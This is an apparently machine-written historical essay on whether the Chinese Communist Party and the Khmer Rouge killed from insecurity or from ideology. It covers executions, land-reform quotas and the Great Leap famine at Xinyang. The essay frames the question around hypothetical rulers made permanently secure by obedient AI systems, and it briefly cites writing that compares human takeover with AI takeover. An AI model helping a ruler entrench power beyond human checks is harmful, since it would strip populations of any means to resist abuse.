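# Mass violence by secure revolutionary regimes, and what it suggests about rulers secured by AI

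## What the claim says and how it can be tested

The Great Leap Forward, the Cultural Revolution and the rule of the Khmer Rouge were episodes of mass death under communist governments in Asia. Mao Zedong, the leader of China's Communist Party, launched the Great Leap Forward in 1958 to collectivise farming and industrialise the country within a few years. The resulting famine lasted into 1961 or 1962 and killed somewhere between 15 million and 45 million people, though a few estimates are higher. In 1966 Mao began the Cultural Revolution, a campaign against officials, teachers and others whom he accused of leading China back to capitalism. It is usually said to have ended with his death in 1976, and estimates of the dead range from several hundred thousand to about two million. The Khmer Rouge, the Cambodian communist movement under Pol Pot, took the capital, Phnom Penh, in April 1975 and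 ruled the country as Democratic Kampuchea until a Vietnamese army drove them out in January 1979. Between 1.5 and 2 million people died in those years, out of a population of about eight million.

People often cite the three episodes together because the rulers in each seem to have been secure, having won a civil war and gained control of the army and the police. On this view, they then caused death on a vast scale mainly to create a new kind of society, rather than to protect themselves. The economist Bryan Caplan (2008) made a general version of this argument in *The totalitarian threat*, a chapter in a book on global catastrophic risks. He wrote that governments such as those of Russia, Germany and China killed over 100 million civilians in the twentieth century, yet "only a small fraction of their brutality and oppression was necessary to retain power". He argued that the main function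 of this brutality and oppression was to change how people behave. The claim has two parts, that the rulers were secure and that they killed to transform society, and either could be false while the other is true.

The same claim matters to people who worry about what advanced artificial intelligence could do for a dictator. *Why Orwell would hate AI* (2024), from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, warned that AI could help such rulers watch their populations and entrench themselves, perhaps indefinitely. The extreme case is an AI-secured ruler, a hypothetical person or small group whose hold on power is guaranteed by advanced AI systems that obey them. Some writers think that such a ruler would lose the main reason to repress anybody. Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, suggests that a world leader with amazing technology and material abundance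 has "less instrumental reason to mess others around", though he adds that sadism and revenge could still move a human ruler to do evil. The three episodes are the obvious counterexample. If Mao and Pol Pot were safe and killed anyway, a guarantee of power would not by itself stop the killing, but the counterexample is much weaker if they were in danger or thought they were.

### Secure against what?

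A revolutionary regime is a government that took power by force through a mass movement and sets out to change the social order as well as the rulers. A military coup that leaves the country's farms, schools and property as they were does not create one. The revolutionary regimes at issue here also have a transformative ideology, a belief that society must be rebuilt on a new plan and that certain groups stand in the way. These groups included landlords and rich peasants in Chinese communist doctrine and city people in that of the Khmer Rouge.

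A regime is consolidated, or secure, when it faces no serious danger of overthrow. That danger can come from below, through a revolt or guerrilla war; from rivals at the top, who may plot a coup or edge the leader out; or from a foreign army. A government can be safe from one of these threats but exposed to another, so the statement that the Khmer Rouge "were secure" is hard to assess unless it specifies the threat.

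Cambodia shows the difficulty. In *Genocidal Consolidation*, Eelco van der Maat (2020) studied mass violence by governments between 1950 and 2004. He points out that the Khmer Rouge had thoroughly defeated the government of Lon Nol, the general who ruled before them, so the remains of his side cannot explain four years of killing. China had no guerrilla war at all during the Great Leap Forward or the Cultural Revolution. Van der Maat therefore agrees with those who call these regimes secure that they faced little danger from below. But he also describes high insecurity and rivalry at the top in Cambodia during those years, and he thinks the rivalry drove the violence.

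Elite rivalry, the competition for power among a regime's leading figures, frightens rulers more than its scale would suggest. Coups are secret, sudden and carried out by people close to the ruler. A leader facing a rebellion can often retreat and fight on, but the victim of a coup seldom can. Van der Maat adds that rivals struggle to trust each other. Two strong figures may both prefer to work together, but each would be safest with the other gone, so neither can convincingly promise to leave the other alone.

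A ruler can also reduce one danger by increasing another. Purging colleagues gives them a reason to strike first. When a regime kills people for their class or ethnicity, whatever they have done, survivors learn that obedience will not save them and become more likely to resist, and the flight of refugees may bring in a neighbouring army. Van der Maat thinks some leaders accept a lesser threat from outside the regime to end a greater one inside it. If so, a regime's eventual removal by a foreign army is weak evidence of which danger its leader had most in mind when the killing began.

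All of this concerns how secure the ruler really was, but his motives depend more on how secure he believed he was. Caplan's sentence is about how much brutality was necessary to keep power. A ruler acts on how much he *thinks* is necessary, and a man whom nobody could have removed may still see plots everywhere. That belief may itself come from ideology. Van der Maat grants that ideology can shape what leaders perceive as a threat, and people who believe that the defeated classes are always scheming to return will see enemies after the real ones have gone. A ruler who killed such people may not have been able to tell whether he acted from fear or from conviction. Historians can look for signs of fear that do not depend on doctrine, such as troop movements around the capital or the sudden arrest of a colleague who commanded soldiers.

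### Degrees of intent

"Mass killing" means the intentional killing of very large numbers of non-combatants, and each dataset sets its own threshold of deaths. Many of the deaths in China and Cambodia do not obviously fit this definition, because nobody set out to cause those particular deaths. Legal and scholarly labels do not settle the matter either, since each is defined partly by the purpose of the violence. *Crimes against humanity under communist regimes* (Karlsson and Schoenhals, 2008), a research review for a Swedish public body, explains how the labels differ. Genocide, under the United Nations convention, requires a specific intent, and the convention leaves out political groups because the Soviet Union and its satellites opposed including them. Terror is violence meant to frighten a society. Scholars seldom use the word for Cambodia, and Karlsson and Schoenhals think this may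 be because it is less clear that the Khmer Rouge wanted to scare people into submission.

It is more useful to sort the deaths by what the rulers intended or knew, and four degrees are enough.

- **Intended.** After their victory the Khmer Rouge executed officers and officials of the Lon Nol government. The deaths were the purpose of the order.
- **Foreseen and accepted.** In April 1975 they emptied Phnom Penh and sent hospital patients out onto the roads with everyone else. Nobody had to want the patients dead, but anyone giving that order could see that many of them would die.
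- **Tolerated once known.** Reports of starvation had reached China's leaders by 1959, and the state nevertheless kept up grain procurement, the compulsory delivery of grain by farmers, in places where people were going hungry.
- **Unforeseen.** In 1958 China set its population to killing sparrows, because sparrows eat grain. They also eat insects. The planners seem not to have expected that more insects would then eat the crops, and whatever hunger followed from that was a blunder.

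These degrees apply to particular decisions at particular dates, and a single disaster can involve several of them. A famine may surprise a government in its first winter but not in its second. So we have to ask what Mao knew when he set, kept or changed a given policy, because asking whether he intended the famine is too broad.

The same distinctions explain why famine deaths should not simply be added to deaths from an execution campaign. Investigators can count executions, at least in part, from graves, prison records and witnesses. For a famine, they estimate excess deaths by subtracting the deaths expected had earlier mortality continued from the total. Both figures are uncertain, and the result does not identify individual victims. More importantly, adding the two tolls mixes deaths that a ruler ordered with deaths that he failed to prevent, yet the sum appears to measure only his willingness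 to kill.

A combined death toll would also mostly reflect one episode, because on the ranges given above the Great Leap famine accounts for roughly 80 to 95 per cent of all deaths in the three episodes. The claim that secure revolutionary rulers killed tens of millions for an idea therefore rests almost entirely on a famine, the case in which intent is hardest to establish. Cambodia raises the same problem on a smaller scale, since the Khmer Rouge executed a great many people but many others died of hunger, disease and overwork. Karlsson and Schoenhals largely avoid the argument over victim numbers, which they call ideologically biased.

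Van der Maat defines "mass indiscriminate violence" as violence that intentionally targets a massive number of non-combatants as members of a group outside the governing coalition, regardless of what they have done, and does not aim at political control of that group. He counts violence during the Great Leap Forward as an example, but the famine mostly killed peasants, in whose name the party ruled. It is at least doubtful that they were a target in his sense, so a reader can accept his theory for the executions in Cambodia without accepting it for the Chinese famine.

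### Two motives, and acts that serve both

A ruler's motive for violence is instrumental when he uses it as a means to something else, here staying in power. His motive is ideological when his picture of a good society requires the violence, whether or not it helps him stay. The clearest way to separate the two is to ask whether he would still have ordered the violence if nothing had threatened his rule. A ruler secured by AI would actually be in that position, which is a large part of why the historical question has attracted interest.

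Real acts often fit both descriptions. Van der Maat's example is Pol Pot's rice policy. Pol Pot's programme called for taking large amounts of rice from the countryside, and he singled out the Northwest region, where a rival faction was strong, for extraction that left people to starve. His communism could have accommodated many other policies, and van der Maat thinks it is unlikely to be a coincidence that he chose one that hurt his rivals. This is a fair point, but it is weakened by the fact that the Northwest was also the country's major rice-growing area. A planner with no rivals who wanted as much rice as possible would have gone there too.

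Caplan's description is similarly ambiguous. He says that totalitarian governments wanted to turn ordinary people, with their selfish concerns, into willing servants of their rulers. Doing so would remake society, but it would also make the ruler much harder to overthrow. Unless there is evidence that a ruler wanted this change for its own sake, it could have been an ambitious form of self-protection.

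Rulers' public statements are weak evidence of which motive they had. Karlsson and Schoenhals stress that an ideology cannot commit crimes but can make them look understandable, or even good, to large parts of a population. A cynic would use the language of class struggle for that reason. Van der Maat also warns against circular reasoning, since scholars may call one communist leader more radical than another because he killed more people, and then explain the killing by his radicalism. Evidence of belief therefore has to come from plans the ruler wrote before the violence, what he told colleagues in private, or losses he accepted for the sake of the plan, rather than from the number of people he killed.

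### Four tests

The case histories allow four checks on the claim. None of them is decisive alone, and each can mislead in its own way.

The first test is when the violence begins. Van der Maat reasons that a leader with a murderous vision who also cares about his own survival should put off the killing until he is most secure, since mass violence is dangerous and a rival can exploit it. Violence that begins when he is least secure therefore points to self-protection. The ideological explanation could still hold if the leader was a zealot who did not care about the danger, but then the violence should come regardless of rivalry, and such leaders should lose power violently more often than others. This reasoning overlooks age. Mao was 72 when the Cultural Revolution began, and a man who thinks he has little time left may not wait for the ideal moment. Violence also makes enemies, so a purge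 in its second year may target colleagues who became rivals because they objected to the killing. The test should therefore use how secure the ruler was just before the violence began.

Self-protection seems a strange explanation for mass killing if most of the dead were starving farmers and their children, who, unlike army commanders, could not threaten the ruler, but Van der Maat's theory offers a reason. He argues that a leader too weak to attack his rivals directly can unleash violence on a helpless group and force every local official to join in or object. Officials who object reveal whose side they are on. Those who join have deserted the rival, who can then be purged with little risk. On this theory, the harmlessness of the victims doesn't show whether the ruler was protecting himself, so one has to look at where the killing happened and who ran the district.

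A third check is whether the violence continued while it was damaging the regime. A ruler who kills only to keep power has strong reason to stop once the killing ruins the harvest, badly weakens the army or provokes a stronger neighbour. If he continues, that suggests he wanted something else. But violence that damages the regime can still protect its leader, who may well prefer a weaker state that he controls to a stronger one that a colleague might take from him. In Rwanda in 1994, by van der Maat's account, the leaders of the genocide against the Tutsi took complete political control of the Hutu population within two weeks, then lost the country to Tutsi rebels after three and a half months. He treats the killing as a rational response to rivals inside the government, even though it ended in defeat.

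The last question is what the ruler did when he learned of the deaths. He might have opened the granaries or punished the official who brought the news. His response is the best available evidence on degrees of intent, but using it depends on establishing what he learned and when. Subordinates who had promised record harvests had good reason to hide the truth, and a leader who heard it could blame the shortage on sabotage by class enemies. His response is weaker evidence of motive. A ruler who hears of a famine and continues his policies may be sacrificing lives to his plan, or he may think that admitting failure would give his rivals an opportunity.

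## How the Chinese Communist Party made its rule secure, 1949–1957

When Mao proclaimed the People's Republic of China on 1 October 1949, his party had beaten the Nationalist army but did not yet control the whole country. Nationalist remnants and hostile local forces were still fighting in many provinces, and the Nationalist leader, Chiang Kai-shek, was moving his government to Taiwan and hoped to return. Over the next four years the party executed at least 700,000 people. This period is useful to compare with the later episodes because the rulers undoubtedly had armed enemies. Executions roughly peaked while those enemies were active and fell as they disappeared, as we would expect if the rulers were killing to protect themselves. However, the party went on searching for enemies long after the fighting ended.

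### Land reform and the execution quota

The party first attacked the rural elite. During land reform, which reached most of the country between 1950 and 1953, teams of officials sorted each village's households into classes, seized the landlords' fields and animals and gave them to poorer families. They also held meetings where villagers accused landlords to their faces, and many of these meetings ended in beatings or executions. Liu Shaoqi, second to Mao in the party, told officials that they had to kill one landlord in a hundred to frighten the rest into obedience. The violence broke the power of the families who had dominated village life, and it gave the peasants who joined in a reason to fear the old order's return.

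Much of the killing had more to do with envy and old quarrels than with class. *Violence in Revolutionary China*, by the historian Zhou Xun, draws on party archives from the south-west. Torture killed seventy people in one county there within twenty days, and one landlord died because a fellow villager wanted his trousers. In Zizhong County, in Sichuan province, villagers beat more than 400 people to death in ten days. Most of the victims were neither landlords nor counterrevolutionaries. The local authorities responded to the killings by telling villagers not to kill in daylight. Some peasants fought the party, and Tufts University's *China*, a case study of the period, reports that their resistance occasionally grew into guerrilla war against the work teams. It also describes villages that avoided violence by pretending they had already purged their landlords.

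The party was also hunting "counterrevolutionaries", a category that included Nationalist agents, former officials, bandits and the heads of secret societies. Until the autumn of 1950 Mao had urged some restraint, because he did not want to strike at too many enemies at once while the economy was recovering. The Korean War changed his mind, and on 10 October, two days after deciding to send troops against the American-led forces in Korea, the leadership ordered a much harsher campaign. Mao told Luo Ruiqing, the minister of public security, that such an opportunity would never come again. Liu Shaoqi remarked that without the din of war propaganda the gunshots would have sounded too loud.

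Local officials held back at first. Many thought the danger had passed, and some feared being blamed for excesses, as officials had been after earlier purges. In February 1951 the leadership set a quota of one execution for every thousand inhabitants, with a lower rate in the cities and a higher one in recently conquered areas. The quota was easier to follow than an instruction to be both "precise" and "ruthless", and it meant officials did not have to weigh each case. The killing soon went further than the leadership intended. Provinces had passed the power to order executions down to prefectures, many prefectures passed it on to counties, and local officials began asking for larger quotas. When officials in eastern Sichuan learned that they would lose this power on 15 April, they executed 6,000 people in six days.

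That alarmed Mao, who warned that the party would lose public sympathy and labour if it killed too many people. In May the leadership returned authority over death sentences to the provinces and ordered a halt to arrests and executions from June to September. Mao also introduced the death sentence with a two-year reprieve, which put condemned prisoners to work. Executions resumed in October under a plan for 100,000 more by the end of 1952. By early 1953 officials had carried out at least 220,000.

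In January 1954 the deputy minister of public security, Xu Zirong, reported that the campaign had led to 2.62 million arrests and 712,000 executions, or about 1.3 executions for every thousand people in China. This figure is best treated as a minimum. Zhou Xun notes that the historians Yang Kuisong, who has worked through formerly secret files, and Frank Dikötter put the true number much higher. In some places officials killed people first and then invented their crimes, and often their names, to satisfy inspectors, so their reports to Beijing were unreliable. Estimates of one to two million executions are common.

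Larger estimates usually cover more than this campaign. The journalist Verna Yu reported Dikötter's estimate that the party killed some five million civilians between 1947 and 1957, a period that includes land reform and part of the civil war. Karlsson and Schoenhals compare published tolls for the early years that range from one million to 30 million, and warn that these cover different kinds of death over different, often vague, periods.

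The party faced real threats. The blogger Tom (2011) summarises Yang's study of the campaign in *Reconsidering the campaign to suppress counterrevolutionaries*. The study opens with the assertion that "Power seized by violence must be maintained by violence" and counts real Nationalist agents among the party's opponents. New non-communist governments have used similar violence. Karlsson and Schoenhals point to Taiwan, where Chiang's government killed almost 28,000 people after unrest in February 1947. That was 4.4 per thousand islanders, more than three times the rate in Xu's report.

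Yet the party does not seem to have based the scale of its campaign on any measurement of the danger. Yang thinks Mao wanted to permanently eliminate every group that might favour a Nationalist return, including people who had done nothing. No known document explains why the quota was one per thousand. In the mid-1920s Mao had used the same fraction for the share of big landlords in the rural population, apparently without a survey, and Vietnam's communists adopted the fraction for their land reform in 1953. So the campaign's purpose was defensive, but Mao's theory of class shaped whom the party feared.

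### Labels that outlived the property

A class label was an official category, such as landlord or poor peasant, that fixed the political standing of a person and their family. Government rules of 1950 based the label on how a family had made its living in the three years before the communists arrived. Landlords lived mainly on rent and did no essential farm work. Rich peasants worked their land but also hired labourers, middle peasants largely supported themselves, and poor peasants had to rent land or hire themselves out. Work teams and the new peasant associations applied these rules village by village, with plenty of room for error and spite. Townspeople received labels such as worker or capitalist. According to *The Common Program of The People's Republic of China 1949-1954*, landlords and rich peasants made up 4.3 per cent of the population, and officials entered each person's class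 in a permanent dossier.

Children inherited their father's class label. A man who lost his fields in 1951 was still classed as a landlord in 1957, when he owned no more than his neighbours, and so was his son, even if the son had never collected rent. The rules allowed landlords to apply for a new status after five years of labour and obedience, but few obtained one, and the party did not remove the label from most of them until 1979. Officials who needed to produce enemies in a later village campaign could therefore start from an existing list. They did not need evidence, because everybody knew which families had bad labels and defending them was dangerous.

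Executions also gave the party new suspects, because it distrusted the victims' relatives. In the mid-1950s Luo Ruiqing put the number of people in hostile classes at 50 million. About 15 million of them were relatives of people the party had executed, imprisoned or placed under surveillance, and he regarded these families as potentially the most vengeful and dangerous.

### Finding enemies after victory

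Stalin had supplied a doctrine to support such fears. In 1928 he argued that class struggle would sharpen as the Soviet Union advanced towards socialism, because classes that were losing everything would resist more desperately. In 1937, when no organised opposition remained, he used the idea to justify terror inside his own party. A party that accepts the doctrine can never be sure it has won, because it treats open resistance as proof of enemies and can treat calm as a sign that they are hiding. After the first wave of executions, China's premier, Zhou Enlai, gave a simpler version, saying it was not strange that the party was still killing and jailing people after its victory, since 30 to 40 million people belonged to counterrevolutionary classes.

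The Soviet Union also gave China both a model of collective farming and a warning about it. From 1929 Stalin forced peasants into collective farms so that the state could take their grain to feed the cities and pay for industry. In 1930 and 1931 the police deported about 1.8 million people from families labelled "kulaks", or rich peasants. Many peasants slaughtered their animals rather than hand them over, harvests fell, and the state kept taking grain. The famine of 1932–33 killed between five and nine million people. Mao had drawn at least part of the lesson by April 1956, when he told colleagues that the Soviets had squeezed the peasants too hard, like someone who wants more eggs from a hen but will not feed it. He admitted that China had made a similar mistake in 1954, when it bought about 3.5 million tonnes too much grain after floods. It cut its purchases the following year.

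China's own collectivisation was much less deadly. Mao pushed for speed from the summer of 1955, and by the end of 1956 nearly all peasant households had joined cooperatives and most had given up private title to their land. Land reform had already destroyed the people most likely to lead resistance. But grain procurement, which began in 1953, also brought violence. In Anhui province, Zhou Xun finds, almost a third of recorded crimes between 1953 and 1955 were "sabotage" of the grain policy. The authorities charged the culprits, including farmers who hid their grain, as counterrevolutionaries, a charge the party had first used against armed opponents. In one part of the province, 32 villagers killed themselves within a month because officials had humiliated or tortured them.

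Executions nevertheless fell steeply. The party had shot about 500,000 people between October 1950 and May 1951. It planned about 21,000 executions of counterrevolutionaries for the second half of 1955 and 28,000 to 29,000 for 1956. Provinces often exceeded such plans, but even several times these numbers would have been far below the earlier level. A purge of state and party employees that began in 1955 punished more than 540,000 people but condemned only about 2,300 to death, over a third of them with a reprieve. If the party had wanted to kill class enemies as an end in itself, it would hardly have cut back while more than 20 million people from landlord and rich peasant families were still alive and under its control. Mao's reasons for slowing the executions in 1951 were also practical, because he thought that killing too many people would lose the party public sympathy and labour.

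In September 1956 a party congress declared that the conflict between classes was largely over and that the main task was economic growth. That year Mao also invited intellectuals to speak freely, under the slogan "let a hundred flowers bloom", and he renewed the invitation in February 1957. That spring students, professors and politicians from the small permitted parties spoke out, and some attacked the Communist Party's monopoly on office. In June the party launched the Anti-Rightist Campaign against them. Historians still disagree about whether Mao had set a trap or had misjudged what people would say.

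Mao estimated that a tenth of China's five million or so intellectuals were "rightists", and the party went on to label about 550,000 people. To fill their quotas, some offices reportedly chose a colleague who had left the meeting to go to the toilet. Many rightists lost their posts or were sent to labour camps or villages, but few were executed. According to Karlsson and Schoenhals, the party has since conceded that 98 per cent of them did not deserve the label. In October 1957 Mao overturned the congress's verdict and declared that the struggle between the working class and the bourgeoisie was still China's main conflict. This was a step towards his later theory of continuing revolution, which placed the enemy inside the party.

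### How secure was Mao at the end of 1957?

Revolutionary regimes are unusually hard to overthrow. *Revolution and Dictatorship* (Levitsky and Way, 2022) counts twenty of them since 1900 and finds that 71 per cent lasted at least thirty years, against 19 per cent of other autocracies. *Social Revolution and Authoritarian Durability* (Lachapelle, Levitsky and colleagues, 2020), a statistical study of all authoritarian regimes between 1900 and 2015, also found that revolutionary regimes lasted longer.

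Levitsky and Way trace this durability to the violence that revolutions provoke. Radical leaders attack powerful interests at home and abroad, often for ideological reasons and at great risk to themselves, and their victims fight back. The resulting war destroys some regimes, such as the Khmer Rouge. In those that survive, fear of the enemy keeps the leaders united. The revolutionaries also build a new army commanded by party members, and they use the war to destroy churches, landowners and other groups around which opposition could form. In China much of this happened before 1949, during more than two decades of civil war and the war with Japan.

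By this measure the party was very secure against revolt. Levitsky and Way class China as a case of full destruction, in which no significant independent organisation survived outside the state. The critics of 1957 had no organisation of their own, and the party silenced them within weeks without using the army. Armed resistance continued on the edges of the country. Zhou Xun describes unrest lasting into the late 1950s in Xikang, a former province on the Tibetan frontier, but it did not threaten the government in Beijing.

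The only serious struggle within the leadership came in 1953, when Gao Gang, the party's chief in the north-east, canvassed colleagues for support against Liu Shaoqi and Zhou Enlai. Two of them told Mao. The leadership condemned Gao at a meeting in February 1954, and he killed himself that August. His supposed ally Rao Shushi, who had run eastern China, went to prison. The party abolished the regional governments that had given both men their power, and no general moved to help them. The mass executions had peaked in 1951, when the leadership was united, so this rivalry does not explain them.

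Levitsky and Way call an elite cohesive if its senior members rarely defect to the opposition, and they argue that Mao's later purges did not respond to any serious threat of defection. But colleagues can remove a leader without deserting the regime, so a cohesive elite did not guarantee Mao's own position. In June 1957 a majority of the Soviet party's ruling body voted to depose Nikita Khrushchev, who survived only by appealing to the larger Central Committee. Khrushchev had denounced the dead Stalin the previous year, and Mao could see what successors might do to a leader's reputation. Mao's own colleagues had dropped "Mao Zedong Thought" from the party constitution in 1956 and had slowed his plans for rapid growth. Still, none of them was trying to replace him, and the army was loyal.

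China was most exposed to attack from abroad. The Korean armistice of 1953 had held and the Soviet Union was an ally, but the United States had troops in South Korea, a treaty to defend Chiang's government on Taiwan, and nuclear weapons, which China lacked. Still, nobody was preparing to invade, and Mao did not sound afraid when he told communist leaders in Moscow in November 1957 that the East wind was prevailing over the West wind.

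## The Great Leap Forward: how policy became famine, 1958–1960

On the same visit to Moscow, Mao predicted that China would overtake Britain in steel production within about fifteen years. The Great Leap Forward, which began that winter with a huge campaign to dig reservoirs and canals, was meant to achieve this. China had little machinery but some 500 million peasants, so Mao planned to use their labour in place of capital, and to bring communism closer by organising them into larger collectives. The targets soon rose. Mao thought China might be able to make 30 to 40 million tonnes of steel a year within three years (*Selected Works of Mao Tse-tung*), up from a little over five million in 1957.

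Few of Mao's colleagues were in a position to object. Zhou Enlai and the economic planner Chen Yun had cut the 1956 targets because they thought them too ambitious, and early in 1958 Mao made them confess that this had been a political error.

### How the grain ran out

The party set up the first people's communes in the summer of 1958, each merging many collective farms into a unit of several thousand households. One of the earliest was Chayashan, in Xinyang prefecture, Henan province. Mao (1959), in *Speech At The Lushan Conference*, recalled that its regulations had struck him as a treasure. He proposed the August 1958 resolution that recommended communes to the whole country, and by the end of the year nearly every peasant household belonged to one. Commune officials took over private plots and animals and fed everyone in canteens, where the food was at first free and unlimited. Tan Zhenlin,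 the Politburo member in charge of agriculture, later admitted that it had been a mistake to tell people to eat their fill. Families no longer had their own food stores to last the winter and depended on whoever ran the canteen.

The 1958 harvest was good, but part of it stayed in the fields because the party had sent so many peasants to other work. In June Mao had proposed a target of 10.7 million tonnes of steel for the year, double the output of 1957, and 90 million people went to work on it, many of them at small home-made furnaces. Xinyang, which had 8.5 million people, put 1.2 million of them on steel, more than half a million on ball bearings and two million on irrigation. Its furnaces smelted no ore, and workers melted down woks, door knockers and temple bells so that officials could report success. Zhang Wentian, a deputy foreign minister, thought the loss of farm labour mattered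 more than the wasted money. Factories had meanwhile hired more than 20 million new workers, whom the state had to feed.

Officials also made peasants adopt farming methods that nobody had tested on a large scale. Peasants had to plant seedlings so close together that the plants choked one another, and plough so deep that they brought up poor soil. Leaders trusted the promised yields enough to cut the area sown with grain by about 9 per cent in 1959. At Rooster Mountain, in Xinyang, a county party secretary began a pilot project to grow 5,000 kilograms of rice per *mu*, or 75 tonnes per hectare. Chinese farmers using modern methods averaged 6.7 tonnes per hectare in 2012, according to Quartz's *China's great famine, according to Yang Jisheng*.

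The press celebrated record yields as "satellites", after the Soviet Sputnik, and other districts had to match them. An official who questioned the figures risked being labelled a "doubter", and the Anti-Rightist Campaign had shown how dangerous a label could be. In Henan the party had condemned some 70,000 people in that campaign, nearly 13 per cent of the national total. The government announced a national grain harvest of 375 million tonnes for 1958 but later accepted a figure of 200 million.

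Officials then based grain procurement on the reported harvests. The best national figures come from the Chinese journalist Yang Jisheng, whose book *Tombstone* The New York Review of Books calls the most authoritative account of the famine. Quartz reports his figures for 1959, when the harvest fell by 15 per cent while state purchases rose by nearly 8 per cent. Much of this grain fed the cities, and some was exported to pay for machinery and repay Soviet loans. China exported just over four million tonnes in 1959, enough to feed about 20 million people for a year at a typical ration of 17.5 kilograms of unprocessed grain a month. LAist quotes Yang as saying that exports continued at the worst of the famine, while grain remained in the warehouses.

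### A worked example

Suppose a village of 1,000 people harvests 300 tonnes of grain. The state takes 25 per cent of whatever harvest the village reports, and the villagers need another 45 tonnes for seed and animal feed.

| | Honest report | Doubled report | Tripled report |
|---|---|---|---|
| True harvest (tonnes) | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Reported harvest (tonnes) | 300 | 600 | 900 |
| Quota rate | 25% | 25% | 25% |
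| Grain taken (tonnes) | 75 | 150 | 225 |
| Share of true harvest taken | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| Seed and feed (tonnes) | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Grain left per person (kg) | 180 | 105 | 30 |
| Months of food at 17.5 kg a month | about 10 | 6 | less than 2 |

The quota rate is the same in every column. The state's actual share is the quota rate times the reported harvest, divided by the true harvest, so a village that reports four times its harvest owes everything it has grown. In the first column, people could fill the two-month gap with vegetables and sweet potatoes from their own plots, if they still had any. In the third, they would probably eat the seed and so ruin the next harvest too.

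Huaidian, a commune in Xinyang's Guangshan County, reached that limit in the autumn of 1959. It harvested 5.955 million kilograms, but its party committee reported 23.05 million. The county demanded 6 million, which was 26 per cent of the reported harvest but slightly more than the actual one. Officials collected 5.185 million. That left about 21 kilograms for each of the commune's 36,691 members, or five weeks' food, and 12,134 of them died between September 1959 and June 1960.

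Officials who could not collect grain that did not exist claimed that peasants had hidden it. Some peasants had hidden grain to survive. Zhou Xun traces the national Anti-Hiding Campaign to a letter Mao sent to provincial leaders on 22 February 1959, and finds that a month later he told a meeting in Shanghai to be relentless and take a third of the crop. Search parties looted peasants' homes, and people in a north-eastern commune chanted that whoever hid a single grain was hiding a bullet. Yet that spring Mao also told officials that peasants had good reason to hide grain from communes that robbed them, and he made communes return pigs and other property they had seized.

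### The warning at Lushan

The leaders already knew something was badly wrong. In April 1959 Mao circulated a report that 25 million people in fifteen provinces had nothing to eat. By July the government had cut that year's steel target from about 30 million tonnes to 13 million. Many of the party leaders who met that month at Lushan, a mountain resort in Jiangxi, expected the retreat to continue. One of them recalled in Time's *No Dissent* that the mood was upbeat and that Mao wrote poems for senior leaders.

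Peng Dehuai, the defence minister, had commanded China's troops in Korea. He came from a poor peasant family in Hunan, and what he saw there in late 1958 made him doubt the reported harvests. In a private letter to Mao on 14 July 1959, he praised the growth of 1958 as unprecedented, called the party's general line basically correct, and did not call for anyone to resign. But he also wrote that the steel campaign had brought "losses and gains", putting the losses first, and that exaggeration had spread everywhere and persuaded the leadership that it had solved the grain problem. He blamed "petty-bourgeois fanaticism" for leading the party into left-wing mistakes and argued that political enthusiasm could not replace economic laws.

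Mao had Peng's letter printed and handed to everyone at the conference. Several people supported Peng, and Zhang Wentian went further in a long speech about why nobody had corrected the false figures. He said officials had punished anyone who expressed doubt, and he asked what the party had to fear from hearing a contrary opinion when it held the sword and the gun.

Mao answered on 23 July. He told the meeting that the party was under attack from inside and outside, and described the crisis as a passing shortage of vegetables, soap and hair-grips. He conceded that there had been a little fanaticism but said the communes had the support of hundreds of millions of peasants. He accepted the main responsibility for the steel campaign, which he called a great catastrophe. If the newspapers printed nothing but the party's failures, he said, the government would deserve to fall, and he would go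 to the countryside and lead the peasants to overthrow it. He thought the army would follow him, but said he would raise another if it refused. He described his critics as only thirty kilometres away from the rightists.

Afterwards Zhou Enlai privately gave Peng a list of the real difficulties, including that Shanghai had only seven days' coal and that grain was still short. Peng asked why he hadn't told the conference. Zhou replied that this would have made the conference sound like a session for airing grievances, and he reminded Peng of the trouble Zhou himself had faced over the 1956 targets.

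On 26 July Mao sent the conference a new instruction to judge the person as well as the letter. Delegates accused Peng of leading a "military club" that plotted against the party. In August the Central Committee condemned him, Zhang Wentian, the chief of staff Huang Kecheng and the Hunan party secretary Zhou Xiaozhou as an anti-party clique. Lin Biao, a general loyal to Mao, became defence minister.

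The party then launched a campaign against "right deviation" and condemned more than three million officials and members. A county secretary who reported a poor harvest now seemed to be repeating Peng's criticism. Officials who had let canteens close or households farm separately risked punishment. The leaders had heard the warning in July, yet in the autumn officials collected more grain from a smaller harvest. This does not fit the view, once held by some Western scholars, that Lushan had at most slowed a retreat already under way.

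### Xinyang

Xinyang was Henan's main grain-producing area and had been a communist base in the civil war. When drought struck in 1959, the prefecture's officials responded with the slogan "Big drought, big harvest". After Lushan, the counties competed to predict the largest yields, and their first predictions totaled 15 billion kilograms. Zhang Shufan, the commissioner responsible for agriculture, kept asking them to reconsider until they had lowered the total to 3.6 billion. He expected between 1.5 and 2 billion. Eight of the nine members of the prefecture's standing committee preferred the higher figure, and Zhang lost his post after he gave his own estimate to the provincial leaders.

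Xinyang's true harvest was at most 1.63 billion kilograms, and one official estimate put it at little more than a billion. Its procurement quota of about 500 million kilograms was only 16 per cent of the reported harvest, but between a third and a half of the actual one. By mid-October, canteens serving 370,000 people had run out of food, and officials were still searching for hidden grain.

Zhang's wife, Li Ruiying, had found people starving at the Rooster Mountain commune in June. She asked Lu Xianwen, the prefecture's party secretary, for 105,000 kilograms of grain. He refused and labelled her a right deviationist. Her replacement reported hunger and was labelled too. In Guangshan, the county party secretary, Ma Longshan, had sent his colleague Zhang Fuhong to try giving each household its own output quota to relieve the hunger. After Lushan, such quotas became a political crime. Ma denied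 having ordered the experiment and struck the first blow at a public meeting against Zhang Fuhong, who died after a week of beatings.

Another commune secretary later told investigators that he had known of 100 or 200 deaths in a single day. Only 40 per cent of the young men who reported for military service had met the minimum weight. He set out three times to inform the county, but turned back each time for fear of being called a right deviationist, and then carried on searching for grain.

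Starving people might have saved themselves by leaving or by telling someone outside, but officials prevented both. The post office confiscated 1,200 letters begging for help, LAist reports, and the authorities forcibly stopped people from escaping, according to the South China Morning Post. About a million people, or one in eight, died in Xinyang between October 1959 and April 1960. Lu objected to the name "Xinyang incident" until his death in 1993. In a defence of his conduct, quoted in the South China Morning Post's *Xinyang was not the only place*, he said correctly that mass starvation had occurred in many places that spring, though this hardly excuses him.

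### Violence by officials

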